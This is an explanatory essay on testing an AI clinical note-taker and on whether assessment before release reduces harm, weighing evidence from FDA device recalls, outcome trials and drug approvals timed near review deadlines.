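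**What is the worst it can do, and can that be undone?** A patient says that penicillin gives her a rash, but the program writes "no known allergies" in the draft note. A doctor who notices the error can correct it in seconds, but if nobody does and a colleague prescribes penicillin a year later, a severe reaction can't be undone. The clinic therefore lets the program write only drafts and requires a doctor to enter any change to the allergy and medicine lists by hand. It also asks how long the supplier keeps the recordings, and settles on 30 days. If the supplier deleted them at once, nobody could check a doubtful note, but if it kept them for years, a leak could expose every patient.

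**Was it tested on cases like ours?** The supplier advertises 99% accuracy. If this means that the program gets 99% of words right, the transcript of a ten-minute, 1,500-word consultation will contain about 15 wrong words, and an error in a word like "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The clinic asks how the supplier counted errors and whether the tests included patients with strong accents, interpreters or a relative who answers for them, because a supplier that cannot answer has probably not checked.

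The doctor who was in the room is the best person to notice an error in an AI-drafted note, provided the doctor reads it that day. After three months of good drafts, a tired doctor may just click "approve". Patients know which medicines they take, so the clinic can show them their notes. It can also compare five random notes a week with the recordings. This takes little work but is slow to reveal rare faults. If one note in 100 has a serious error, the check will find one about every 20 weeks. The clinic can track how many corrections doctors make, since a sudden drop means either that the program has improved or that the doctors have stopped reading the drafts.

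**What happens after an update?** The supplier may build its program on another company's model, which can change without the supplier planning it. The clinic asks for two weeks' notice of any change, a description of what is different and a way to return to the old version. If the supplier refuses, the clinic at least knows that its own tests could go out of date at any time.

### A trial on 100 past cases

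The clinic randomly selects 100 recordings of past consultations, which it made for training with the patients' consent. It also picks ten difficult ones, with interpreters or several people talking, and counts those separately so that they do not distort the error rate. A clinic without recordings could make some over a few weeks while its doctors keep writing their own notes.

The two doctors first agree on what counts as a serious error and how many serious errors would rule the program out. For each recording, one doctor lists the facts that the note must contain, such as symptoms, medicines, doses, allergies and the plan. The doctor does this before seeing the program's draft, because a fluent draft makes it easy to overlook what is missing. The other doctor then compares the draft with the list and marks each error as serious or minor.

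Suppose the program makes no serious error in the 100 random cases. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or six bad notes a week. The trial is good at exposing a poor product and bad at confirming an excellent one:

| True rate of serious errors | Serious errors per week | Chance of a clean trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 2 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1 every five weeks | 90% |

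A clean result therefore justifies using the program only if a doctor reads every draft. The clinic learns even less about small groups of patients. If none of the ten difficult recordings led to a serious error, the error rate in such consultations could still be as high as 26%. The trial also counts only the errors that the doctors recognised. If they overlook one serious error in five, the upper limit for the random cases rises from 3% to nearly 4%.

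Suppose the program makes two serious errors, both in consultations where a relative did much of the talking. The clinic could decide to switch it off for such visits. But the clinic would be wrong to drop those visits from the results and report the rest as free of serious errors, because it chose the exclusion after seeing where the program failed. A fairer test would apply the new rule to another 50 or 100 recordings.

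The clinic should check the doctors' own notes in the same way. If the program leaves out an important fact in six of the 100 cases and the doctors left one out in nine, rejecting the program for its six omissions would make little sense. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the clinic should not conclude that the program is better either. It should also compare the kinds of mistakes, because a doctor in a hurry tends to leave things out, while a language model may add an examination that never took place, and the next reader has no reason to doubt it.

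When the supplier announces an update, the clinic can run the same recordings through the new version and read only the notes whose facts have changed. If seven of the 100 have changed, reading them might take an hour. The recordings remain a fair test only if the supplier does not use them to improve the program, so the clinic should forbid that in the contract.

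## Does assessment before release reduce harm?

The clinic's trial takes many hours of its doctors' time, and it helps patients only if it leads to fewer harmful errors in their files. Red teaming, hazard analysis and safety cases also take many hours of work, and they help only if they reduce harm. People who say that assessment before release works may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

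| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Assessment finds faults | A list of faults written before release, compared with what later goes wrong |
| Developers fix those faults | A record of what they changed, and a new test |
| Fewer people come to harm | Harm per use in similar systems with and without the assessment |

Suppose a system's faults would harm 100 people in its first year. Assessors find the faults that would harm 60 of them, the developer tries to repair the faults that would harm 40 of those 60, and the repairs protect 30. The assessment has prevented 30% of the harm, although the developer could truthfully say that assessors found the causes of 60%.

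There is good evidence that assessment finds faults. Google's pilot of STPA and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra both found some. OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio reported, but the public version had filters that blocked the dangerous requests anyway, so nobody knows whether the fix prevented any harm.

Organisations don't always fix the problems they find. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

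### Clinical studies and recalls

For AI, the best data on the third claim again come from medical devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, up to August 2024. They asked whether devices with a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device works in a clinical setting, had fewer recalls.

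| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. Lee and colleagues found an association in the same direction, with an odds ratio of 2.8, but they looked at largely the same products.

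The difference shrinks when Ren and colleagues adjust for the devices' other features. The raw shares in the table differ by a factor of 2.8, but the adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 1.39 for devices with missing information. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval), a range that includes both a slightly lower risk and a much higher one.

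Ren and colleagues count a feature as raising the risk if the model gives at least an 80% probability that it does. This standard is lenient because it allows up to a 20% chance that the feature makes no difference or lowers the risk. For a radiology product that combines software and hardware, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily.

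One likely reason for the weaker result is hardware, since products that include a physical device had far more recalls than software-only ones (12% against 2%). Imagine that these rates apply whether or not a maker runs a study, and that hardware is part of 10% of the studied products but 50% of the others. The recall rates would then be

studied: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%

not studied: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7%

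The gap in this example looks much like the real one, even though the studies prevent nothing. The 10% and 50% figures are invented, but any large difference in hardware between the groups would have a similar effect.

The adjusted figure could also be too low, for two reasons. First, the model adjusts for whether anyone had reported problems with a device. If skipping a study lets more faults through, and those faults lead to problem reports and then recalls, this adjustment removes part of the study's benefit from the estimate. Second, with only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible factors, Ren and colleagues chose a method that pulls weak estimates towards 1, to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern.

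### What a recall measures

Even a precise result about recalls would be weak evidence about injuries. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for reports of problems. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and 56 of the 77 devices with reports had not been recalled. They matched records by name, so they may have missed some, but recalls and reported problems clearly overlap only in part.

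A recall can also be a sign that a maker is acting responsibly. A maker that finds a fault and recalls the device the same week protects patients, but in these figures it looks worse than a maker that ignores complaints and recalls nothing.

The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices involved people not using the product as its maker expected. Even a well-run study would not find such problems if it only measured how accurately the software reads stored scans.

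Makers that run clinical studies are probably more careful in general, so they are also more likely to choose good suppliers, train hospital staff and check every update. Their devices would then fail less often even if they learned nothing from the studies. Researchers can adjust for differences in hardware, which the FDA's documents describe, but no public record measures how careful a company is. Some makers in the "missing information" group may also have run a study without publishing it, which adds to the uncertainty.

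### Three devices out of 1,357

A more direct test is whether patients do better when doctors use the device. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for such tests among all the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices. Three of the trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute.

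This is consistent with 505 devices having had a clinical performance study, because such a study may measure only accuracy. A device must be accurate to help patients, but accuracy is not enough. For example, a sepsis alert that is always right does not help if it arrives an hour after nurses have started treatment.

The search relied on device names and on trial numbers in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. Still, covering even a tenth of the devices would take 45 times as many outcome trials as the search found.

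Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Investors reward a young company for FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device even if it has not been shown to help patients. A trial costs money and could produce a bad result.

Outcome trials also need many patients. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain illness die, and a device would reduce this to 4%. Researchers would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

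### Drugs approved close to a deadline

Research on medicines avoids some of these problems because review deadlines, and not only the maker's character, affect how thorough the assessment is. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and in return has promised to review most applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for urgent drugs and ten months for others, down from an initial 12. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) shows that decisions began to cluster just before these deadlines. An urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

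If hurried reviews are worse, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported this pattern in 2008. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. A severe problem meant a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

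The numbers are small enough that a few warnings could change the result. The corrected percentages correspond to severe problems in about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others. If four of those 13 turned out to have no severe problem, and four more of the other drugs turned out to have one, the shares would be 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

In Carpenter's 2012 paper, which covered 337 drugs, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically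 significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had a published result to defend.

Late approvals might include more dangerous drugs even if nobody hurried, because reviewers can approve a plainly safe drug early, while a doubtful one keeps them busy until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by comparing the late approvals with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed. They report that the link remained.

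Comparing drugs by approval date is a cleaner test, because a drug is not inherently more dangerous when a holiday is near. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, compared with an average of 7.4% in other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths.

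Cohen and colleagues checked whether the drugs approved in December were different to begin with. The link held after they accounted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. American companies also did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because a popular drug attracts more of them, but there is no obvious reason popular drugs would be approved mainly before holidays.

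Together, these studies make it fairly likely that a careful review prevents some harm that a hurried one misses. They compare thorough reviews with hasty ones, and don't test whether a review is better than none. The reviews were also done by an agency that can refuse a drug or limit its dose based on trials in patients. A company testing its own chatbot before a launch date has the same reason to hurry, but doesn't need a regulator's approval to release it.

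### Ritual and false reassurance

Kroll and colleagues class much of today's AI auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". Companies and standards bodies have designed many kinds of reports on models and datasets, but few researchers have checked whether these make anyone safer. A company can fill in every form and release the product regardless. The people who do the work may not notice if it is useless, because a year can pass without an accident even when an assessment has missed something.

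Researchers have not shown that these assessments are useless, either. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that documents can be crucial when people use them to make decisions. They give the example of the "error budget" at large technology companies, the amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, the company delays new features. Managers can overrule the delay, but they must explain why afterwards.

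As the error budget suggests, one can check whether an assessment is only a ritual by asking what result would have changed the decision. If a company has assessed 50 products and never delayed, altered or cancelled one, either its products are excellent or its decisions don't depend on the assessments.

An assessment can increase harm if it makes people less careful. Suppose an AI note-taker makes 100 serious errors in 10,000 notes, and doctors read 90% of the notes closely enough to catch any error, so 10 errors get through. An assessment then helps the developer cut the errors to 50, but the doctors hear that the program has passed and read only 70% of the notes that closely, so 15 errors get through. Patients are better off only if the doctors keep reading more than 80% of the notes closely.

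The remedy is to report the system's remaining errors as prominently as the fact that it passed, and to measure how closely people check it afterwards. Developers who measure only the system's errors would miss the problem, because those errors fell by half.

### The cost of delay

Assessment delays a system's release, and people it would have helped go without it in the meantime. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that if the FDA is too strict about medicines, patients miss helpful treatments now and companies develop fewer new drugs in future.

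Suppose a program that detects strokes would save 400 people a year from serious disability. A three-month assessment would cost 100 of them that benefit. Suppose also that one such program in ten has a hidden fault that would disable 2,000 people before anyone noticed, and that the assessment catches half of these faults. On average it prevents

0.1 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 100 cases,

which exactly balances the delay. A six-week assessment that caught the same faults would be well worth having. A year-long one would do more harm than good even if it caught every fault.

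The same reasoning complicates the drug studies. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients the drugs helped. If regulators are usually too cautious, quicker reviews might do good overall, despite the side effects. But Cohen and colleagues point out that it would make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up in December.

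Ren and colleagues suggest that if devices with weak evidence prove riskier, hospitals could introduce them in a controlled way with extra monitoring. This would give regulators an option between immediate release to everyone and a long wait.

### A study that could settle the question

The best test would be to require assessment for some products and not others, and to let chance decide which. A government that plans to introduce a requirement anyway could phase it in by lottery. It might sort AI medical devices into 60 types, such as programs that read chest X-rays, and draw lots to put 20 types in each of three groups:

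| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Group B | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Group C | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

In year 2, researchers would compare new devices in group A with new devices in groups B and C. If AI models improved that year, all three groups would benefit, so researchers would not mistake the improvement for an effect of the requirement. The lottery would also spread careful and careless makers roughly evenly across the groups.

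To test all three claims, the researchers would record which faults the assessments found and what the makers changed. To measure harm, they would have doctors examine a random sample of patients' files without knowing which group each device was in. They would also record how often hospitals used each device and how long each maker had to wait before selling it.

Makers might rush devices out just before their group's date, as the FDA's reviewers may have rushed drug approvals before their deadlines. This would make group B look worse in year 2 and the requirement look more effective than it is. The government could reduce this problem by announcing each group's date only a few months ahead.

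A study of whether requiring assessment before release reduces harm would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction, it would need about 380 harmful events across similar numbers of uses with and without the requirement. That means examining about 43,000 uses if one in 100 causes harm without the requirement, or 4.3 million if one in 10,000 does. The real numbers would be higher, because patients who share a faulty device tend to be harmed together.

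The EU's postponed rules will allow a weaker version of this study, since they apply to AI used in hiring and credit scoring eight months before AI in products such as lifts. It is weaker because lawmakers chose the dates rather than assigning them at random, and because a rejected job application is hard to compare with a lift accident. But if authorities start counting harms and uses now, they can at least see whether each kind of harm falls when the rules covering it take effect.

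AI companies could run an experiment sooner. A company that releases 200 small updates a year could run its usual tests on all of them and give a randomly chosen half an extra week of red teaming. Suppose 10% of updates that get only the usual tests have to be rolled back, and the extra week would halve that rate. Detecting the difference would take about 430 updates in each group. One company would need more than four years to release that many, but ten such companies pooling their results would need about five months.

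Catastrophes are too rare for any of these experiments to show whether assessment prevents them. Researchers can still test whether assessors would find a dangerous fault. They can secretly plant several in a model and count how many the assessors report.
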